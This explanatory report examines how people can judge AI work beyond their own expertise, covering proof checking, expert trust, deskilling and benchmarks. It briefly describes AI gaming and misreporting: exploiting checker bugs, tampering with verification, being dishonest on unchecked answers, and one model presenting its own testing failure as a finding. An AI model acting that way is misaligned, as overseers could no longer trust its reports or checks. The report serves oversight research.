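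Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, asked when a person's conversation with a single language model amounts to an interactive proof. The main condition is that each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule written by a model. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, then draws requirements at random and checks the schedule against the original records. The organiser may also ask the model to explain an entry to help decide where to look, but a good explanation does not count as evidence, because asking for one has no known minimum chance of exposing a false claim.

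Random checks are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a tenth of the requirements fail, 29 random checks will find a failure at least 95 percent of the time. If only one of the 200 requirements fails, the organiser needs 598 random draws to be equally confident, and would do better to check all 200. Mathematical proof systems avoid this problem by spreading each error out. The PCP theorem shows that a prover can encode any certificate for an NP question so that a checker who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a worthwhile chance of noticing a fault, but ordinary schedules and reports are not encoded this way.

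People also make mistakes while checking, and Zhang and colleagues' formulas account for this. Suppose that a tenth of the requirements would fail in a bad schedule, the model always answers properly, and the organiser does each check correctly 99 percent of the time. It still takes 29 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 percent, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a perfect schedule is only 0.99^29, or about 75 percent. If the organiser is right 90 percent of the time, it takes 32 checks, and the guaranteed chance falls to 3 percent. The actual chance may be higher, because not every mistake makes a good schedule fail. Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as the checker in their simulations, so it is still unclear how reliable people are at such checks.

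### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A program can check far more steps than a person can, with far fewer mistakes. In November 2026 mathematicians relied on such a check to accept a proof that none of them had followed.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It says that the points where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the hypothesis matters because it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

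On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. He released it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

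Code like this is a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. It is a certificate in the same sense as the factors of 8,051, but much longer. The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that the proof was correct. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

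None of this required anybody to understand the argument, so mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true well before they could explain why. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on both versions, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He is also working on an account that people can read. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

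They did not have to trust the AI, but they still had to judge the statement, the definitions and the checking program.

Lean can confirm that code proves a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the right one. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Code may also prove less than readers assume. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

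The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of it in Mathlib before the proof existed, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

A formal proof establishes the intended theorem only if the terms in its statement are defined correctly. Mathlib already had a definition of the zeta function that people had checked, but newer theorems often need new definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. According to Xena, Buzzard had not met anyone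 who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He thought the proof working was the best evidence that they were right, presumably because a wrong list would make the theorem false.

Lean checks each step of a proof with a small program, its kernel, which can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked. One defence is to use several independently written checkers, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

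Rubinstein checked the original proof with Lean's kernel and a second, independent one, and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. Six kernels accepted the short version. He published his scripts, and other mathematicians got the same result on their own machines, so the verdict doesn't depend only on his check of the original, which he ran with Claude Code, another Anthropic product. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran their checkers on an export of the proof that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in the source could interfere with the result.

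People could not have produced this proof, or even read it. They could still judge whether it was correct because their part of the work was small and other people had already done much of it.

### Where certificates run out

All of these methods assume that the AI does not control the check, and mathematics alone cannot ensure that. An AI that could alter the checking program could make it accept anything, just as one that could see the coin could pass the ball test without looking at the balls. This is not hard to prevent if the AI is superhuman only at mathematics. But an AI that is better than people in every field would also be better at breaking into computers and at persuading their owners to let it in.

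Many questions have no certificate. No short piece of evidence shows that a novel is good or that a pension reform will be fair. Marro and colleagues mention subjective evaluation as an area without the structure their method needs, and leave open whether the method could work for policy analysis. A measurement can later show whether a storm forecast was right, but somebody may have to decide before then whether to evacuate.

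Dividing a question into smaller ones does not always help. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how people could decide whether a new AI is safe if other AIs had done most of the research. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. A safety assessment might involve deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a more capable one. That question is smaller than whether the new AI is safe, but it is still fuzzy. Dividing the task is useful if people judge the parts better than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how far this is true in safety research.

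Someone also has to combine the parts into a judgment of the whole. Suppose that ten studies indicate that an AI is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion if they are independent, but it could be as high as 10 percent if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. Studies by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, which can happen without any intention to deceive. Debate typically breaks a claim into a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every part is true. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine parts that are uncertain and correlated.

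Even if a proof is perfect, someone has to decide whether the formal statement means what people intended. Mathematicians have agreed for generations on what the Riemann hypothesis is, but there is no agreed formal version of "this system will not harm people". A version that left out one kind of harm could look as convincing as the faulty statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone who suffered that harm might notice the omission even if they couldn't follow a line of the proof.

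## How people judge experts in fields they do not know

People can't quickly check most of the expert advice they get. A patient, for example, has no quick calculation that would show whether a diagnosis is right. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Philosophers and sociologists have since worked on versions of this question, mostly for cases where the expert knows more in one field but not in every field. A doctor knows more than the patient about medicine, but probably not about the patient's own trade.

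### The novice and the two experts

The modern version of the problem comes from the philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*. Two people who both claim to be experts contradict each other, and a novice has to decide which of them to believe without becoming an expert first. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert's are good. He listed five sources of evidence:

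- *The arguments each side gives.* The novice usually can't tell whether the premises are true. But if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this a delicate matter, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.
- *Agreement from other experts.* This helps only if the others might have noticed a mistake. The followers of a guru add nothing to the guru's word, however many of them there are.
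- *Appraisals by other experts*, including degrees and professional licences. These are only as good as the people who award them.
- *Interests and biases.* Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies that nonprofit organisations sponsored, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those that drug companies sponsored.
- *Track record.* Goldman thinks this may be the novice's best source.

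Goldman argues that a novice can use an expert's track record, even though checking the expert's past answers seems to take the same expertise. He distinguishes *esoteric* statements, which only experts can assess, from *exoteric* ones, which anyone can, and notes that the same statement can change from one to the other. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an expert could assess it, but on that day anyone in the street there will know whether it was right.

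Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must have a source of knowledge that other people lack. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses an effective medicine from tens of thousands. Experts with such a record can then vouch for people they have trained or assessed, so a few good track records can support trust in many experts.

### Whether using the evidence already takes expertise

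*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) agrees that people use these five sources but argues that using them well takes expertise that novices lack. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, for example, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out whether a mechanic replaces brake pads too often, the driver would need data on many mechanics whose customers drive in similar ways.

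The other sources have similar problems in long disputes. Well-prepared debaters can seem more convincing than real experts. Both sides usually have people with excellent credentials, and each can accuse the other of being biased by money. Agreement is especially hard to assess because scientists have to rely on one another. A biologist can reasonably accept the theory of evolution partly on trust, but an outsider can't easily tell this kind of reliance from blindly following others.

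Levy concludes that people use these sources to extend trust they already have. When they check an expert's credentials, they trust the expert if they already trust the institution, whether it is a leading university or a fringe institute. Checking the credentials more carefully would not change their minds.

The best reply starts from Levy's own remark that disputes tend not to last when the track record is easy to understand. If so, the disputes he discusses are the ones that remain after the five sources have settled the easier cases, and they are weak evidence of how useful the sources are in general. An eclipse also gives people a reason for trust that does not depend on whom they trusted before, because it darkens the sky for everyone.

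Many fields make no such predictions. For these, Grundmann proposes in *Experts* that laypeople treat members of the scientific community as competent by default, because science selects its members through training and open competition. Laypeople can then follow the consensus among those members. This reply is weaker, because anyone who doubts that science works this way would have to study it closely to find out. Levy's objection therefore has much less force where anyone can read the results, but it still holds where people dispute how to measure success, as they do over whether lockdowns did more good than harm during the COVID-19 pandemic.

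### Judging from a neighbouring field

Many people who judge experts know a neighbouring field. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe two forms of this expertise. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in the language of a field that one does not practise. A journalist might acquire it after years of talking to physicists. *Referred expertise* is skill from one field applied in another, as when someone who has managed the construction of a particle detector takes charge of building a telescope.

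Collins tested the first kind on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics. He and one of the physicists answered the same technical questions in writing, and most of the specialists who read the answers could not tell which were his. This showed that he could pass for a physicist, but not that he could catch a physicist's mistake.

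Interactional expertise gives people some of what Levy says novices lack, such as a sense of who relies on whom in a field. But people acquire it by talking to practitioners, so they are likely to pick up any mistake the practitioners all share.

Referred expertise misleads people who do not notice its limits. Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when an expert decides a question in someone else's field from his or her own reading of the evidence. In one of Levy's examples, a person who can reliably assess claims about the evolution of viruses typically cannot say whether a lockdown does more good than harm. The boundary between fields can also be hard to find. The physicist William Happer denies that people are causing climate change, and at least one philosopher counts him as a trespasser, but climate science draws heavily on physics. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails*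 that outsiders have relevant skills more often than most philosophers have recognised. To use those skills well, an outsider also needs a refined sense of how to defer, and to whom.

Knowing how AI systems go wrong is a neighbouring skill for a doctor who uses one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Their medical knowledge and AI training together did not fully protect them. This is a single trial, and it is still unclear how often people with neighbouring skills catch an expert's real errors.

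### When the expert is an AI that is better at everything

Suppose the expert is an AI that is better than people in every field. The other experts are similar AIs, and it argues better than anyone. Some of Goldman's five sources of evidence would then remain much more reliable than others.

An AI that could argue either side flawlessly would sound the same whether it was right or wrong, whereas a human expert who is wrong may stumble over an objection. The AI's arguments would therefore lose most of their value as a sign that it is right. People could still give weight to any step they can check without the AI's help. A second AI might point out which steps to check, as in debate, a method researchers have tested with non-expert judges.

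Agreement from other AIs is useful only to the extent that they make different errors. Goldman analyses agreement with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that expert *X* believes claim *H*. If a second expert, *Y*, also believes it, this multiplies the likelihood ratio from *X* alone by

P(*Y* believes *H*, given that *X* does and *H* is true) / P(*Y* believes *H*, given that *X* does and *H* is false)

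*Y*'s opinion adds nothing to *X*'s if *Y* copies everything from *X*, because both probabilities are then 1, and so is the ratio. The same is true if *Y* copies *X* four times out of five, whether *X* is right or wrong, because the ratio is then 0.8/0.8, which is also 1.

AI systems probably fall between complete copying and complete independence. Suppose that each of two AIs is right about 90 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, and that a person starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false. If one AI endorses the claim, the chance that it is true rises to 90 percent. How much a second endorsement adds depends on how many errors the two AIs share:

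| Share of the first AI's errors that the second also makes | Chance that the claim is true if both endorse it |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 98.8% |
| 60% | 93.5% |
| 90% | 90.8% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

If the AIs were identical, a thousand endorsements would leave the chance at 90 percent. It is also hard to tell which row applies, because counting shared errors requires knowing which answers are wrong.

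AI models plausibly share many errors, since they learn from much of the same text. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, warn that two models may agree that an answer is balanced when an expert would disagree with both. When they had models assess the quality of the sources in AI-written news answers, models they had calibrated to experts' standards matched the experts' consensus much better than uncalibrated models did. Forum AI, the company behind the paper, develops such calibrated judges, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison does not measure how many errors the models share.

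Disagreement between AIs remains useful even if agreement does not, because incompatible answers can't all be right.

Credentials add little beyond the judgment of the examiners who grant them. A medical degree is evidence of skill because people who know medicine have examined the holder. The only examiners who know as much as this AI are other AIs, and their approval has the same weakness as their agreement. Human examiners can confirm that the AI passes the tests they can mark, but they can't check its more advanced work.

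People can still discover some of the interests behind an AI's advice. A patient can find out that a drug company owns the AI recommending its drug. The AI's own aims are harder to discover, especially if it is better than people at hiding them. A person who discovers a bias has a reason to distrust the advice but still doesn't know the right answer.

Of the ways people judge experts, the track record remains the most useful for judging an AI that is better than they are. If the AI predicts an eclipse that doesn't happen, people can see that it was wrong, however well it explains the failure. Track records can be very precise in fields such as storm forecasting, where results are measured. But they cover only questions whose answers eventually become clear to everyone. An AI that could tell which of its answers people would later check might be accurate about those and careless or dishonest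 about the rest.

Copying can spoil even a perfect set of track records. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round, and some interpreted the results more reliably than others. They could all see how accurate the others' predictions had been. In one version the scientists worked alone, and in another they also moved their estimates towards those of the scientists with the best records.

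In the simulation, copying made the scientists less accurate on average and made a scientist's number of followers a weaker sign of accuracy. Some scientists had good records in the early rounds through luck, and others copied their errors. The estimates then became so similar that it was hard to tell from the records which were more accurate. For example, if a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the expected difference in score between estimates of 70 percent and 72 percent takes about 8,400 tosses to reach two standard errors. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited 50 rounds before copying. AI models that learn from one another's output could have the same problem, although the simulation is much simpler than any real field.

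### What a neighbouring skill can still catch

When an AI has general superiority, adjacent expertise can't give a person comparative competence, but it may still give sufficient competence if any good piece of work has to meet some condition. For example, a chemist who could never design a factory can still add up the materials going in and out. If the AI's design takes in 1,000 kilograms an hour and accounts for only 940, it is wrong or incomplete, and the chemist can say so without understanding the rest.

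The check can still miss small errors, and once the factory is running, the chemist needs measurements that the AI could not have altered. Even then, the check would miss a poisonous by-product that weighs the right amount.

Interactional expertise is likely to be less useful than this. If AIs did most of the work in a field, people who wanted to learn its language would have to learn it largely from AIs, and would then be judging AIs by what AIs had taught them.

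### Whether the skill lasts once AI does the work

People may also lose the skills they need to judge work once an AI does it for them. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the first study of the question, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. Four centres in Poland introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

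Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was observational and the two groups of patients differed somewhat, so some of the drop may have had other causes. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination hardly changed.

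A later study in Norway found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
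|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the doctors got worse between the first phase and the last, five got better and two stayed about the same. But the study was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, which is nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The inexperienced doctors gained practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss.

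Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. That would not help people who oversee an AI they use every day, since their situation is closer to the Polish doctors'.

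In a three-year study in Japan by Okumura and colleagues, doctors who also used AI kept getting better at finding adenomas without it. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. They also found more large adenomas without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. If so, doctors' overall detection rates could rise while they became worse at noticing serious growths. The study was observational, however, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

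Learning with AI may also help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

All these studies measured how well doctors find growths, and none tested whether the doctors could still tell when the AI was wrong. Most of the doctors had learned to find growths before they used AI, so the studies provide little evidence about people who have never done it unaided. If AI is ahead only in colonoscopy, people in related fields still use their own skills. A pathologist who examines tissue under a microscope every day can still tell whether a growth that the AI marked was an adenoma. If AI also did the pathologist's work, that skill might fade too.

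## Benchmarks and graded work: is AI ahead field by field or across the board?

A pathologist can check an AI's colonoscopy work only while pathologists are still good at pathology. If AI already leads in many fields, people have fewer neighbouring fields from which to judge its work.

In December 2026, AI was ahead of the best people in some fields, including parts of mathematics, but behind ordinary employees in others, such as planning research. The number of fields where it led was growing quickly. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and some comes from people who graded AI on tasks from their own work.

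### Counting the fields

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, sorts tasks into families and counts the share of families in which a system's average quality reaches a threshold. If each threshold is the best human score plus a margin, the result measures how widely the AI is superior. *Coverage* is the share of task families in which the AI beats the best human group by a set margin:

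coverage = (families where the AI's score ≥ best human group's score + margin) / (all families)

General superiority means a coverage of 1. In the invented example below, scores run from 0 to 100 and the margin is 5. The AI's score in each family rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 100. Bold scores count towards coverage.

| Task family | Best human group | AI now | AI in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
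| Chess problems | 60 | **98** | **100** |
| Storm forecasting | 70 | **82** | **92** |
| Mathematics | 75 | **88** | **98** |
| Software | 80 | 84 | **94** |
| Medical diagnosis | 78 | 80 | **90** |
| Contract review | 82 | 79 | **89** |
| Visual puzzles | 95 | 88 | 98 |
| Chart design | 85 | 70 | 80 |
| Research planning | 80 | 62 | 72 |
| Household repairs | 90 | 20 | 30 |

Over the next year, coverage rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the AI's average score rises from 75 to 84, passing the human average of about 80. Someone who looked only at averages could then call the AI superhuman even though people were still ahead in three families.

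Coverage also depends on the margin and on how fields are divided, even if the AI's performance stays the same. With no margin, coverage would be 0.5, because the AI is slightly ahead in software and diagnosis. Splitting mathematics into five families, with the AI ahead in each, would also raise it to 0.5. A margin can make it hard or impossible for the AI to count as ahead when people score near the top of the scale. In visual puzzles, the AI needs a perfect score, and if people scored 96, even that would not be enough.

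Whether AI is ahead can depend on which people it is compared with. In October 2025, 29 teams competed on 17 data-science problems, such as predicting which patients would return to hospital. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026, *AgentDS Technical Report*) later ran eight AI systems on the same problems without human help. The systems ranked between 9th and 14th, so they beat the median team but not the best ones. The teams could use AI too, so the result doesn't compare AI with unaided people. The teams also had ten days, while the AI coding tools had ten minutes per problem. But teams scored zero on any problem they skipped, which probably made the median team look worse than it was.

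*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI researchers usually call a problem solved once an AI working alone beats a human baseline. Some of these baselines are weak. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on difficult medical cases in which an AI system got at least 80 percent of the diagnoses right and physicians got 20 percent. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them search online or consult colleagues.

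### Whether AI pulls ahead in many fields at once

If one general ability contributed to an AI's scores in every field, improving that ability would raise all the scores. Statisticians call such a shared influence a common factor. The stronger this factor is, the more likely AI is to overtake people in many fields within a short time.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the test-takers' abilities and the tests' difficulties together. In a common form of the method,

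expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores rise with ability. This is nearly the Elo formula, with a benchmark as the opponent.

The index gives each model only one *C*, so it assumes a common factor and can't show that one exists. A better test is whether a model's scores stay similar when Epoch computes the index for one field at a time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 for software engineering. By Epoch's estimate, the best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the scales are comparable, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering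 scores equals about five months of progress. That suggests a strong common factor, with some real differences between fields.

But newer models tend to have more data, more computing power and better training than older ones, so their scores in unrelated fields could rise together even if those fields required quite different abilities.

The index also misses differences that show up in practical work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on it in November 2026, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable scored 17 percentage points higher when Epoch graded both models on Epoch's own work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields but judged it bad at software engineering.

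Even a perfect common factor would not make AI overtake people everywhere at once, because the human scores it has to beat also differ. In the example above, the AI improves at the same rate in every family, but its coverage reaches 0.9 after three years and stays there for five more, until the AI catches up on household repairs. Real robots are also far behind on household tasks, where Margondai and colleagues cite a success rate of 12 percent. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* describes research in which AI improved across many workplace tasks without sudden jumps. That fits a steady rise in coverage better than AI taking the lead in everything at once.

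### Work that people still do better

Epoch's test of AI models on its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) is some of the best evidence of where people still lead. Six models each made one attempt at each of 11 tasks, without human help. The tasks came from five areas, including graphic design, research planning and the study of AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee. Epoch judged the results by the standards it expects of its staff.

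In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. None of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

A model that meets 82 percent of the requirements may still be far from able to do the job, because, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*, it may succeed mainly on the easier ones. In one experiment they describe, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

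That was a failure to judge its own work. Hong found another such failure, in which models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI that was better than people across the board would also be better at judging work, but these models did not show better judgement in Epoch's fields.

Two features of the test may make AI look further behind than it is. Epoch sets the standard, so a model can lose marks for departing from Epoch's style even if outsiders would find the work just as useful. Epoch also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing tasks that AI can do makes it more likely to fail all the remaining ones, however much it has improved overall.

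People are also still more reliable than AI on some very easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right repeatedly, including on close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

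A small error rate matters more when a system has to be right every time. If a model has a 97 percent chance of being right on each try and its errors are independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is 0.97^5, or 86 percent. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, since a model that misreads a picture once may well misread it again. The questions came from known failures, so the results show where models are weak, not how often they fail at easy tasks in general.

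### How quickly human leads disappear

Many human leads over AI have not lasted long. Margondai and colleagues report that in late 2023 experts scored 65 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the best model scored 39 percent. Models passed the experts about a year later. In the same July 2026 review, they list ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, among the areas where people still have an advantage. Models had scored under 5 percent on it in 2025, but by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

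ARC-AGI-3 replaced those puzzles with interactive environments that players have to explore. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. The scores then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | – |
| Before September | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
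| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI's setup preserves the model's reasoning from one call to the next. The foundation attributes the difference between the two scores to this engineering, not to the model's raw ability. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the foundation reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score as 79 percent.

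Better software around the same model may therefore be enough for AI to succeed at a task it now fails. In the data-science contest, for example, Claude Code and Julius AI both ran on Claude Opus 4.7, but on the retail banking problems Claude Code scored 0.553 and Julius AI scored 0.132, where 1 is the best score.

People still lead in some areas. In Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, top players still win an estimated 85 percent of games, compared with 20 percent for the best model. Other leads have disappeared so quickly that it would be unwise to rely on this one. AI's current failures are a poor guide to where people will still be skilled enough to judge it in a few years.

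### Why open-ended judgement might lag for longer

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

Such a gap may last because it is easier to train a model on work that a program can mark. A developer can train a model on millions of mathematics problems this way, but no program can reliably mark a million research plans, and finding out whether a plan was good may take months. Epoch's results fit this view, since models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that required judgement.

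The leading average score rose from 65 to 82 percent between October and November, which is some evidence against a human lead in open-ended work, if the two rounds are comparable. But the averages do not show how much of the gain came from open-ended tasks. People also set the standard for open-ended work, so a human lead there is harder to confirm than a lead in chess.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also argues that no achievement in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if AI begins to improve itself. But AI could outperform people in a field long before employers stopped hiring them, so this claim about jobs gives little reason to expect that people will remain better judges.

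Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that one system will be best at everything. They argue that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat one that divides its effort among many. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem that no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including countless ones nobody would want to solve, so it does not rule out one AI outperforming people in every human occupation.

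Many specialised AIs could together be better than people in every field, just as a single general system could. People might still find the specialised AIs easier to judge, because systems trained differently could make different errors and expose one another's.

### Forecasts of general superiority

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, about a milestone close to general superiority. To reach it, an AI would have to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it happens this century. Even then, the best tenth of professionals might still outperform the AI, and people might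 still lead in physical work.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

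This record is a reason to take dates well before 2047 seriously, but not a strong reason to settle on a particular one, because predicting next year's benchmark scores is a different task from predicting when AI will lead in every occupation. That date also depends on the slowest occupation, as coverage did on the slowest part of the invented example, and fast progress in mathematics is weak evidence of when AI will lead there.

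### When people can no longer write the answer key

Most benchmarks depend on someone knowing the right answers, and experts already get some of them wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. For 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that avoided all 16 mistakes and gave the official answer to the other 83 questions would score only 84 percent.

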